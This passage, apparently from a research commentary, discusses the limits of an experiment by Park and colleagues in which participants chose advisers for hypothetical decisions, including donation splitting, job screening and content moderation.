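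The experiment studied advice rather than allocation. Its choices were hypothetical, and nobody stood to gain or lose a scarce place. Park and colleagues also inferred the decision each participant favoured from a questionnaire about values, so participants might have decided differently in practice. Three of the new tasks came closer to allocation because they affected other people: dividing a charitable donation, screening job candidates and moderating online content. When asked who should act for them in these tasks, participants declined all three advisers 40 per cent of the time and otherwise chose among them almost equally. But they chose as the person delegating the decision, not as a job candidate whom the adviser might reject.
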